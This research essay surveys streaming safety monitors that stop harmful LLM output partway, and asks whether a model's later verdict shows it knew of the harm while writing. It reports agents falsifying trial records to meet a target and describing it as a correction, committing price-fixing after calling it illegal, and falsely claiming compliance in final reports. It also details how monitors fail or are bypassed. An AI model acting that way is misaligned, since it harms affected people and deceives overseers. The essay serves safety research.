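In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result. They fine-tuned five classifiers on whole answers from seven models, then tested them on prefixes. With the first 30% of each answer, the classifiers kept about 85–95% of their whole-answer score for ranking harmful answers above harmless ones. The two results are compatible, because Mishra and colleagues cut every answer at the same fraction of its length and did not run the classifiers as monitors. A classifier can rank fragments well and still score many harmless ones above a fixed threshold.

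### Labelling the tokens

One remedy is to train the monitor on labels that show where the harm is. Li and colleagues first tried to find harmful words by comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored version gave them, and then by asking a capable model to pick them out. Neither method gave reasonable labels. They finally had a language model label each sentence, and counted every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. These labels are crude, since "kitchen" is labelled harmful if the sentence describes making a weapon in a kitchen.

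During training, a second scorer judges the whole answer, and a penalty keeps the two levels consistent. If c_hol is the score for the whole answer and c_tok is the highest score of any token, training tries to raise

1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok

This is 0.91 when both scores are 0.9, but only 0.28 when c_hol is 0.9 and c_tok is 0.2. The penalty therefore discourages the monitor from labeling an answer harmful without labeling any of its tokens harmful. In use, the monitor scores only tokens and stops the answer once it has counted k harmful ones. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%.

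The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average it needed 18% of the tokens, or roughly 75 words in an answer of typical length for this dataset. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 97.5 on a combined measure of accuracy (macro F1), against 92.8 for the classifier that read the full text. At the two smaller sizes, the full-text classifier scored very slightly higher.

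The consistency penalty relies on the assumption that harmful tokens occur only in harmful answers. It still allows the same word to be harmful in one answer and harmless in another, because the monitor scores each token based on the request and the preceding text. In a false accusation, "murder" could count as harmful after the person's name and harmless elsewhere.

The labels are a bigger problem, because Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if at least one of its sentences was harmful. This reduced the number of harmful answers from 14,064 to 12,837. Some of the 1,227 removed answers were probably harmless, but this step would also remove harms of combination. For example, the gardening advice that spells out a city contains no harmful sentence. Only 160 of the remaining answers came from harmless requests. The 18% therefore mostly measures harms that were evident in the request,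 and it may be far too low for harms that were not.

Counting tokens is also a problem when a single late word completes the harm, because the monitor may never reach k. Lenin and colleagues noticed a similar problem with very short harmful answers. Their monitor can stop an answer after one token that scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens that each score at least 0.70.

Labels that mark exactly where the harm starts seem to help mainly with speed. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested a monitor on 813 unsafe answers, with a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of cases. The monitor caught 83.6% of the unsafe answers, with a median delay of 5 tokens. In a small pilot without these labels, it caught 85.0%, but the median delay was 25 tokens. When only whole-answer labels are available, the training method in *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates where the harm begins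 and refines that estimate during training.

### Training on the final verdict

The alternative is to give every prefix the label of the finished text. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers describe a monitor of this kind for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Let y be 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let p_t be the monitor's estimate after t tokens. Training reduces the sum, over all positions, of

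−[y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)]

If 100 training texts share a prefix and 30 of them turn out harmful, this penalty is lowest at p_t = 0.3. The monitor therefore learns the prefix risk for the mixture of texts in its training data, not for the model it will guard.

As training proceeds, the researchers gradually replace the current estimate p_t with the highest estimate so far, because a service cannot undo its decision to stop an answer and a later fall in the estimate would come too late. Taking the maximum makes the monitor's output differ from the true prefix risk, which falls whenever the text takes a harmless turn.

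A prototype monitor refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved system, which focused more narrowly on chemical weapons and screened requests as well as outputs, blocked more than 95% of a large set of automated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

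*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which judges the answer together with the request because some answers make sense only in that context. A probe on the writing model's hidden states checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are impressive for a narrow group of harms, but they show little about how well a monitor would catch false accusations.

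Cunningham and colleagues also changed what the probe learns, because they wanted it to detect the onset of visible harm. Suppose two texts share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. The penalty used in 2025 pushes the probe's estimate towards 0.5 throughout the opening. They consider this wrong because the opening is harmless, although 0.5 is the correct estimate of prefix risk.

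Their new penalty weights each position by the exponential of the probe's score there. A position with a score of −4 counts about 3,000 times less than one with a score of 4, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty. But a high score in a harmless text incurs a large penalty.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a monitor that relies only on forecasting. For each training prefix, four models wrote four continuations each, a safety classifier scored all 16, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. An average of only 16 scores can easily be off by 0.1, but the monitor learns from a great many of these averages.

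Of the same 813 unsafe answers, the largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. The comparable Qwen3Guard monitor, which detects where unsafe content begins, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both stopped about 4.5% of harmless answers that resembled harmful ones. When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst of the 16 continuations as the target instead of the average, the on-time rate rose to 95.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.8%.

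### Where the harm began

These figures are weaker evidence that harm is detectable very early than they appear, because in 91% of the 813 answers the first unsafe sentence was also the first sentence of the answer. A monitor had to stop those answers within one sentence to be on time, but it didn't have to predict anything beyond that sentence.

Lenin and colleagues collected 144,721 unsafe answers as training data, and 97.8% of them were harmful from the first token. They attribute this to the models that wrote the answers, which tend to start complying immediately. A monitor trained on these answers can do well by judging only the request.

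To test whether their first monitor was judging only the request, they gave it pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. A monitor that judged only the request would never get both right. Theirs got both right for 13.9% of pairs. Relying on the request is a serious fault in a monitor because models often respond differently to the same request. In Mishra and colleagues' data, at least one of seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 requests, but all seven did so for only 18.

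Lenin and colleagues then wrote 106,043 more answers, in which about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. An early attempt raised the score on matched pairs to 88% but barely improved the results on public tests. The safe and unsafe answers had come from different models, so the monitor may have learned to recognise the models' styles. The researchers next had one model write both answers in each pair, and averaged the new monitor's weights with the old one's. After these changes, false alarms on six public test sets fell from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6. On one of those sets, the monitor still missed 30% of the harmful answers.

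A reader can often recognize an answer that complies with a harmful request from a sentence or less. None of these studies measured how much text a reader needs to recognize a false accusation or a security flaw spread over two functions.

### Harm without a harmful phrase

In conversation, a reply can be polite and still encourage something dangerous. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) addresses such implicit harm by reading the hidden states of the model that is writing, as SafeSwitch and ForeSight do. Its score at each token is

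g_t = f_t − α c_t + β r_t

Here f_t estimates whether harm will begin within a set number of tokens, and c_t measures signs of a safe or supportive reply, which count against an alarm. The last term, r_t, measures whether the hidden state has moved away from the request in a direction typical of harmful answers. The constants α and β set the weights, and a running average smooths the result. The monitor has only 387 trained parameters and slows the model by about 2%, compared with 79% for a Qwen3Guard monitor.

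On a set of conversational replies, AERIC ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 71% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen3Guard. On personal advice, the figures were 86% and 82%. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The researchers took these scores at the end of each reply, so they measure how well a monitor recognises implicit harm in a complete text, not how early it does so. A rate of 71% is low even for that easier task.

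A separate test of AERIC's timing used openly harmful requests and a threshold that allowed false alarms on at most 10% of safe examples from another dataset. Depending on the model and the set of requests, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens in 47% to 74% of cases and kept an average of 24 to 42 tokens from the user. These figures don't strictly measure lead time, because nobody had marked where harm began in the answers, or whether they contained any. An alarm during a refusal would also count as a success. With Qwen3-8B on one set, the alarm sounded within eight tokens for 57.5% of requests, which suggests that it often reflected the request.

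*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a forecast to check an alarm. A small Qwen3Guard monitor reads each token. If it flags one, a second version of the same model predicts a summary of what will follow, reasons about the whole and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the answer only if both versions classify it as unsafe. In the paper's example, a monitor might stop at the word "overdose" in a text that turns out to be about preventing overdoses.

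When GPT-4o wrote the text, FreoStream reduced wrongful refusals from 28.4% to 7.2% and successful attacks from 17.2% to 12.5%. Without the forecast, wrongful refusals were 28.7% and successful attacks were 12.0%. The forecast therefore reduced false alarms, and the better detection came from a separate change in how the researchers trained the monitor.

A check that starts after an alarm cannot make that alarm go off any sooner. FreoStream's tests measure whether the system stops an answer and how long the whole process takes, but not how much harmful text comes before the stop. The model keeps writing while the check runs, so the service has to either hold back the new text or let the user see it before the check finishes.

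### Stopping early, waiting and withdrawing

Reducing false alarms usually means waiting for more text. *Run One, Get Two* reports that lowering the allowed false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised the median delay of the Qwen3Guard monitor from 7 tokens to 17. A service can hide that delay from users by holding back a short stretch of text, as Sel and colleagues propose for deletions.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers of 400 tokens each, at 50 tokens a second, and in 100 of them harm becomes visible at token 101.

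| Policy | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless answers stopped | Harmful tokens shown before each stop | Delay in display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a forecast at token 80 | 90 | 495 | 0 | None |
| Stop on visible harm at token 120 | 95 | 99 | 20 | None |
| The same, with 20 tokens held back | 95 | 99 | 0 | 0.4 seconds |
| Judge the finished answer before display | 98 | 50 | 0 | 8 seconds |

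Here the forecast stops more than five harmless answers for every harmful one. Holding back 20 tokens avoids most of those errors and delays the output by less than half a second. The forecast would be a better option if the harm took 200 tokens to recognise, or if the model were taking actions that a service could not hold back.

Some systems release text in larger units. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes SentGuard, which holds each sentence until a classifier has checked it. This suits many harms that arise from a combination of parts, because the parts already on the screen are harmless without the last one. In the false accusation, for example, the service needs to withhold only the sentence that contains the allegation.

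When an answer omits a warning, holding back the end of it does not help, because the dangerous advice is already on the screen. Stopping the answer could even cause the harm if the monitor reacts to the mention of bromide and cuts off the sentence that says not to eat it. It would be better for the service to add a warning.

A monitor also depends on the software around it to stop the output. During tests of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, a flaw in that software let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the monitor had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues initially mistook one resulting report for a successful universal attack.

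A service can also display an answer immediately, judge it when it is finished, and withdraw it if it is found harmful. Li and colleagues point out that the user may have read the harmful text by then, though withdrawal can still stop people from returning to it or sharing a link. In the arrangement they describe, a separate classifier judges the answer, so a withdrawal is not evidence of what the writing model recognised, even though it may look to the user as if the model changed its mind.

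## Whether recognising a harm afterwards shows that the model knew

When a model condemns its own finished text, people may take the verdict as an admission that it knew what it was writing. The argument against that reading is short:

1. The harm is a property of the whole text.
2. When the model chose the token at position t, it had only the request and the prefix.
3. The later verdict depends on text written after t.
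4. Therefore the verdict is no evidence that the model knew of the harm at t.

Recognising a false accusation in a finished biography does not seem to show that the model knew of it in advance. After the first sentence, the model's input contains nothing harmful, and its later judgement depends on an allegation it had not yet written. But each of these conditions holds only for some harms and some positions in the text.

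The word "knew" also needs a meaning that an experiment could test. In a weak sense, a model knew of a harm at a given point in its output if it would have judged correctly when stopped there and asked. In a stronger sense, it knew only if it represented the harm while writing, without being asked.

### Harm that the request already shows

The first premise fails for harms that are evident in the request, and there researchers can ask the model about the request directly.

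*Prefix Probing* (2025) asked a model whether each of a set of harmful requests was unsafe, had the same model answer the request normally, and scored the answer for harm. In about 5% of cases, the model had called the request unsafe and still answered harmfully. The lack of a finished answer cannot explain those cases, because the model called the requests unsafe without seeing one. However, the instructions encouraged caution by telling the model to choose "unsafe" if the request might break any safety policy.

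*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) made a similar comparison with actions. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked which option Dana should choose, the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest entry. When it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model took an action it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than in matched versions without the pressure.

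Both versions of a scenario contain the same facts, so missing text cannot explain this gap either. Missing computation might explain it, because the model could reason before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. The model chose the violation less often after reasoning about the stakes than after a task of the same length unrelated to morality, so extra tokens alone do not account for the improvement. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 had a gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base weights, had none large enough to detect.

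### What a model can predict of its own text

At position t, a model's only input is the request and the prefix. Its hidden states may already contain a good deal of information about what it is likely to write next, because the same model will generate the rest of the text.

G. and Lindsey (2026) concluded in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct settles on a topic before its first token. They gave it open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. The answers covered far fewer topics than the base model's. When they supplied an opening on a different topic, the model became less certain about each next word.

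The researchers also asked the model, after it had answered, whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. They then replaced the stored computation over the user's prompt with computation from a prompt on another topic. In all eight subject areas, this could make the model wrongly report that its own opening came from outside. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model must have been comparing the answer with something it had stored before writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that some Claude models can also use earlier intentions to recognise supplied text, but calls the ability highly unreliable.

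So a later verdict can draw on the model's state from before t as well as on text written after t, which weakens the claim that it depends only on the later text. However, a topic is much easier to settle in advance than a harm, and Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did not represent even one hidden word until it had spelled the word out.

Correctness is a closer parallel to harm, because both are properties of the finished answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two estimates of correctness. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, estimated after the model has seen it. With "incorrect" in place of "harmful", P(IK) corresponds to 1 − V before the first token.

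The researchers could get P(True) just by asking the model, but they had to train it to estimate P(IK), using 30 of its own sampled answers to each trivia question. Given one trivia question it usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the largest model gave the first a higher P(IK) 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With no further training, the figure fell to 62% on school mathematics and 61% on predicting the last word of a passage. So the model could learn to predict its own success, but what it learned carried over only partly to new tasks.

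A model's ability to predict its own success may partly be a sense of which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other's, so at least a small part of the prediction was specific to the model.

Later work treats the two estimates as answers to different questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as

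p_question = P(c = 1 | x)

p_answer = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

where c is 1 if the answer is correct, x is the request, z is the model's reasoning and ŷ is its answer. If both estimates are exact, the first is the average of the second over everything the model might write. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven of ten attempts. It should report 0.7 beforehand, and something close to 0 after a failed attempt that it can check. The second report does not contradict the first or reveal that the model was hiding something. In the same way, a model could put the risk of a false accusation at 5%, write one, and then condemn it, having been right both times.

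Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after answering. The later estimates were usually better, though mostly by a modest amount. The gain was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal the most about the answer. In the open models, probes on the hidden states before the answer did better than the confidence the models stated at that point. Kale also trained a predictor to estimate, from those early states, the output of a probe applied after the answer. The predictor recovered much of the later probe's improvement in calibration, which measures how well confidence matches the actual success rate.

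Some of what a model reports afterwards was therefore available beforehand. But calibration is a lenient test of this. Finlay and colleagues point out that a model that always states its average success rate is well calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a predictor could learn that 5% of biographies have harmful endings without being able to identify which ones.

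### A time limit on the excuse

An experimenter can test whether the model's verdict depends on later text by cutting the finished answer at position t and asking the same model the same question about what remains. If the model judges the full biography harmful but not the version cut before the allegation, its verdict depended on the allegation. If it judges both versions harmful, either the request or the opening was enough for that verdict, or the model labels text harmful too readily. Asking the same question about a harmless biography cut at the same position helps distinguish these explanations.

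At each cut, the experimenter needs to ask the model two separate questions. The first is whether the text so far is harmful, which locates the onset of visible harm by the model's own judgement. The second is how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, which asks the model to estimate the prefix risk V. If the experimenter asks only whether "this answer" is harmful, the model may guess at the missing text and combine the two judgements.

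An experimenter needs only a few queries to find the shortest prefix that the model classifies as harmful. For a 400-token answer, they can repeatedly halve the part where the verdict changes and reach a single token in nine steps. This works if the verdict changes only once. It would fail on an answer that recommends bromide and then warns against eating it, because the verdict should change back.

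Missing text excuses the model only for the tokens before the harm's onset. If an answer has 400 tokens and the harm becomes visible at token 120, the model wrote the last 280 tokens with enough text in its input for a competent reader to object. Token 120 is a borderline case. The model chose it from a harmless prefix, but could in principle have taken account of what the token would complete when computing its probability.

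A model can be excused for not recognising a harm only until the harm becomes visible. This excuse never applies to a harm that is evident in the request. An omitted warning becomes visible only at the end of the answer, so the excuse applies to the whole answer. Gemma-2-9B continued 500 tokens of harmful text long after the harm had become visible, although it identified the text as harmful when asked.

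The time limit applies only to missing text. A model that reads less well than the reader who set the onset may not recognise the harm until later, and that further delay might be excusable for some other reason. A harmless prefix also does not rule out knowledge of risk. If V is 0.9 at token 50, a model that could estimate V had reason to stop 70 tokens before anyone could point to a harmful word.

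### Four explanations of the gap

A model that writes something harmful and recognises the harm only when asked afterwards may have missed it earlier because too little of the text existed, because it had not done enough computation, or because nobody had asked it to check. It may also have recognised the harm while writing, without this changing its output. Stopping the model partway through should produce a different result under each explanation.

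| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Missing text | The model passes the prefix even after reasoning about it, a second model does too, and both object once they see the rest |
| Missing computation | Given the same prefix, the model gives the wrong verdict at once and the right one after reasoning |
| No question asked | The model gives the right verdict on the prefix at once, but shows no sign of recognising the harm if nobody asks |
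| Recognition that did not govern the output | The model notes the harm without being asked, or an intervention confirms that its hidden states represent it, and it continues anyway |

More than one of these cases can apply to the same answer. At token 50, the model may not yet have written the text that makes the harm recognisable. At token 150, it may have written that text but not have been asked whether it is harmful. At token 300, it may recognise the harm in its own reasoning.

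An early study of factual errors shows how easily recognising an error afterwards can be confused with having known about it at the time. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and incorrectly claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. They also asked about US senators who had attended particular universities, and about routes through a list of flights. Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made to defend wrong answers, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

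The researchers described this as snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes to stay consistent with it. They chose questions that the models should be unable to answer in a single step, yet both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. The best explanation for the wrong first word is therefore that the models had not done the computation the answer required. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 10% or less on the prime number questions.

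The later question was also easier. Checking whether 9,677 is prime takes many divisions, while checking whether 13 divides it takes one, and the model could be asked about 13 only because it had already written it. GPT-4's answer shows that it could test that factor, but not that it knew the number was prime when it said "no". The false multiplication is harder to excuse, because the model already had the whole problem in its input and could have rejected 13 in one step.

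Even the 87% should be treated with some caution, because every claim in the check was false and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. In the prime-number task, GPT-4 could answer "no" both when it made the original mistake and when it corrected it. The other two tasks are more convincing because GPT-4 had to answer "yes" to make the mistake and "no" to correct it. Including true claims in the check would have shown how much of the score came from a tendency to say "no".

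Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested the same idea with better controls. They collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, which weakens the evidence that the models were trapped by their own mistakes. When the researchers asked the original question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases.

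So in nearly all of these answers, the correction had no suppressed fact to bring out. The questions were obscure, which favours this result, and 72 of the answers came from a single small model. Sadi and colleagues also asked the models to supply the right fact, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one. A model may recognise that a named person was never convicted of murder without being able to say what that person did for a living.

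Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that one invented claim made the next more likely, by 8% in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 71% in one of the larger ones. As a model began an invented claim, its next-token probabilities spread out, a sign of uncertainty. They narrowed again within about one token, but the model's disagreement with a stronger model lasted several times longer. Using this spread to detect errors would therefore give almost no warning after the first mistake. Chakrabarti concludes that the failure is invisible to the model. This goes too far, because hidden states can contain information about an error that the spread does not show.

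The best evidence that a question can be the missing ingredient comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished turn, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when it is the user's)

If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models, and adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced it by 89.3%.

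"Wait" contains no information about the error, so these models already had what they needed to correct it. The word is not quite neutral, though, because in ordinary text it often comes just before a correction. The comparison between user and model also changes more than the apparent author, since a model responding to a user begins a new turn, and restarting a turn is enough to restore many refusals.

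The result was much weaker for mistakes the models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them and could not find the rest even when invited to. Experiments that insert blatant mistakes will therefore tend to support the explanation that the model had the knowledge but nobody asked it to check, while experiments that use a model's own mistakes will more often indicate that it lacked the knowledge.

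The explanation that the model recognised the harm at the time but produced it anyway is the hardest of the four to establish from a later verdict. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents targets they could meet only by breaking a rule, and later asked them to judge their own conduct. Grok-4.20 condemned 46 of its 49 violations, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview condemned 22 of its 23. The researchers call this deliberative misalignment, which implies that the agents knew at the time. But the agents were judging a complete record in answer to an explicit question about ethics, so the figures alone are consistent with all four explanations.

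What an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence of what it knew. In one task, Minimax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It noted that the other 25 had a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. It then suggested that these might be data entry errors and overwrote all 25 records with lower values. Its reasoning contained every relevant fact before it changed any record, so the harm can't be explained by text it had not yet generated. Yet it described the change as a correction. It may have recognised the falsification and disguised it, or it may have produced the justification without representing the act as dishonest. Fable 5's price-fixing is a clearer case, because the model called the conduct illegal in its reasoning and then went ahead.

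### How the question can prompt the verdict

People seldom ask whether an answer was harmful unless they suspect that it was. A model that has learned from human conversation may therefore treat the question as evidence of harm. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful, and people ask this question after half of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. Then about 34% of the answers they ask about are harmful. A model that had learned these frequencies would raise its estimate of the probability of harm from 2% to about 34% from the question alone.

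The question also directs the model's computation. Someone who walks past a misspelt sign every day may spot the mistake at once when asked whether the sign is spelt correctly. The question doesn't hint at which letter is wrong, but it gives the person a reason to look. A correct answer shows that the person can find the mistake, but doesn't show whether they had noticed it before.

The wording of a question can also lead models to under-report harm. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in a described situation with how they did behave. When models were asked directly, the correlation was only 0.04, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement and raised the correlation to 0.16. A model's advance denial that it would write something harmful is therefore very little evidence about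 what it will write.

Models can also give false accounts afterwards. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that break rules during office work, reports that Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in its final report after 12 of 20 judged violations, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of 10. An agent that falsely reports compliance may have missed the violation or may be concealing it. So neither admitting a harm afterwards nor failing to admit it establishes whether the model was aware of it at the time.

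A model's verdict also depends on who appears to have written the text. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged their own answers less accurately than answers from elsewhere, partly because a model tends to rate its own output as plausible. The models Tsui tested corrected the user's errors more readily than their own. If an experimenter presents the finished text as someone else's work but the prefix as the model's own, the later verdict will look better for reasons unrelated to the ending.

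### A test and an illustrative result

A good test would use harmful answers that a model wrote without any supplied opening. The experimenter would ask the model about harm after the request, after successive prefixes of the answer and after the whole answer, using a fresh copy of the conversation each time so that no question affects the text or a later verdict. Each question would need several wordings, including one in which "no" means harmful. The model would answer once immediately and once after reasoning.

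The harmless controls have to match the harmful cases at each stage. When the model judges a prefix, the best controls are prefixes of answers to the same request that ended harmlessly. These are useless when the model judges the request alone, because its input is identical in both cases and its verdicts can differ only by chance. That stage needs different requests on the same subjects as controls.

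Reblitz-Richardson also instructed each model to take the wrong action, to check that the experiment could detect a gap at all. A similar control here would be to insert an obviously harmful sentence into some of the prefixes. If the model approves those too, its approval of the other prefixes means little.

A second model would judge the same prefixes without seeing the endings. If it objects earlier than the writing model, the text contained enough to raise the objection and the writing model failed to use it. The second model should also estimate how likely each answer is to turn harmful. If it predicts this as well as the writing model does, the writing model's forecast may come from reading the text rather than from special access to its own intentions.

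Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful answers that it wrote. It recognises the harm in 40 from the request alone, in 20 more by the midpoint of the answer, in 35 more only at the end, and in 5 never. In this invented example, the share of harms recognised ranges from 40% to 95%, depending on when the experimenter asks.

A model that recognises 95% of its harmful answers after completing them is a good judge of finished text, provided it also judges most of the harmless controls to be harmless. This result doesn't show what the model could recognise when it began the answer.

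For the 40 harmful requests the model objected to, the fact that the answer was not yet written does not excuse any part of it. The experimenter still has to subtract false alarms from that 40. Suppose the model also objects to 10% of the matched harmless requests, and to 10% of the harmful requests it does not really recognise. It then recognises about 33 of the 100 harmful requests, because 33 plus 10% of the remaining 67 is about 40. Calling a request harmful is also different from predicting a harmful answer. A model might call the request harmful and expect to refuse it, so the test needs a separate question about how the answer will end.

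For the 20 answers, the model could have judged the text harmful by the halfway point if asked, so the excuse that the harm was not yet visible does not cover the second half. This does not show whether the model could have recognised the harm at the first token. Testing cuts at more positions would show how much of the first half the excuse covers.

The argument from missing text is strongest for these 35 answers, but their number alone does not prove it. Suppose the second model objects to 10 of them at the midpoint. In those 10, the harm was already visible, and the writing model needed more computation or was worse at detecting it. In the other 25, neither model found anything wrong at the midpoint, and the later verdict gives no reason to think that the writing model knew by then. Missing text may excuse the model for nearly the whole answer if it would have recognised the harm only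 in the last sentence, but for little more than half if it would have done so just after the midpoint.

The 5 cases do not show that the model failed to recognise a harm. It may have recognised one and denied it, the wording may have been poor, or the judge who selected the answers may have been wrong.

These numbers don't measure how often recognition prevents harm, because the sample contains only failures. Suppose the 100 harmful answers came from 1,000 requests. The model recognised 900 of the requests as harmful, refused 860 of them, and answered the other 40 harmfully. It failed to recognise the remaining 100 requests, and answered 60 of those harmfully. Only 40% of its harmful answers would then come from requests it had recognised, even though it recognised 90% of all the requests and refused about 96% of those.

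### The strongest case for each side

The best argument that the model knew applies after the onset. A question placed after the answer doesn't change the hidden states over that answer, so an immediate verdict adds only the computation at the question and the final position. If that is enough for a correct verdict, the model had already done most of the computation needed to recognise the harm by the time it wrote the next word. It also had the same weights and the same text, so the missing step must have been small.

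This argument fits a definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which treats knowledge as "behaviorally accessible" if some tested condition elicits a correct response. The paper applies this definition to facts that a model gets wrong under one wording and right under another. Applied to harm, it would imply that Gemma knew what it was continuing. But "some tested condition" is too lenient for a yes-or-no question, because each extra wording, like each repeated check, adds another chance of a false alarm. A stricter version would require the model to be right under most wordings and to recognise the harmless controls as harmless.

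The best argument on the other side is that a model's ability to identify a harm when asked does not show that it did so while generating the text. When a harm is visible only in the completed output, the model often cannot identify it even when asked until late in the text. More reasoning will not always help, since Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that no model of reasonable size can foresee every ending that its input determines. Sadi and colleagues also found, in an experiment with ordinary questions, that the natural assumption that a model had suppressed the truth was wrong almost every time.

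Most of the apparent conflict disappears once each side states which tokens it means. For tokens written before the onset of the harm, a later verdict by itself is very weak evidence that the model knew, and only a question asked earlier, a probe or the model's own reasoning can provide stronger evidence. For tokens written after the onset, anyone who denies that the model knew needs a reason other than missing text.

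The remaining disagreement is about a model that has the harm in its input and would immediately call it harmful if asked, but shows no sign of representing it unless asked. Such a model knew about the harm only in the weak sense. To test whether a particular model fits this description, researchers would have to look for a signal of the harm in its hidden states at the last written token, before any question is asked, then alter any signal they find and check whether the next words change.
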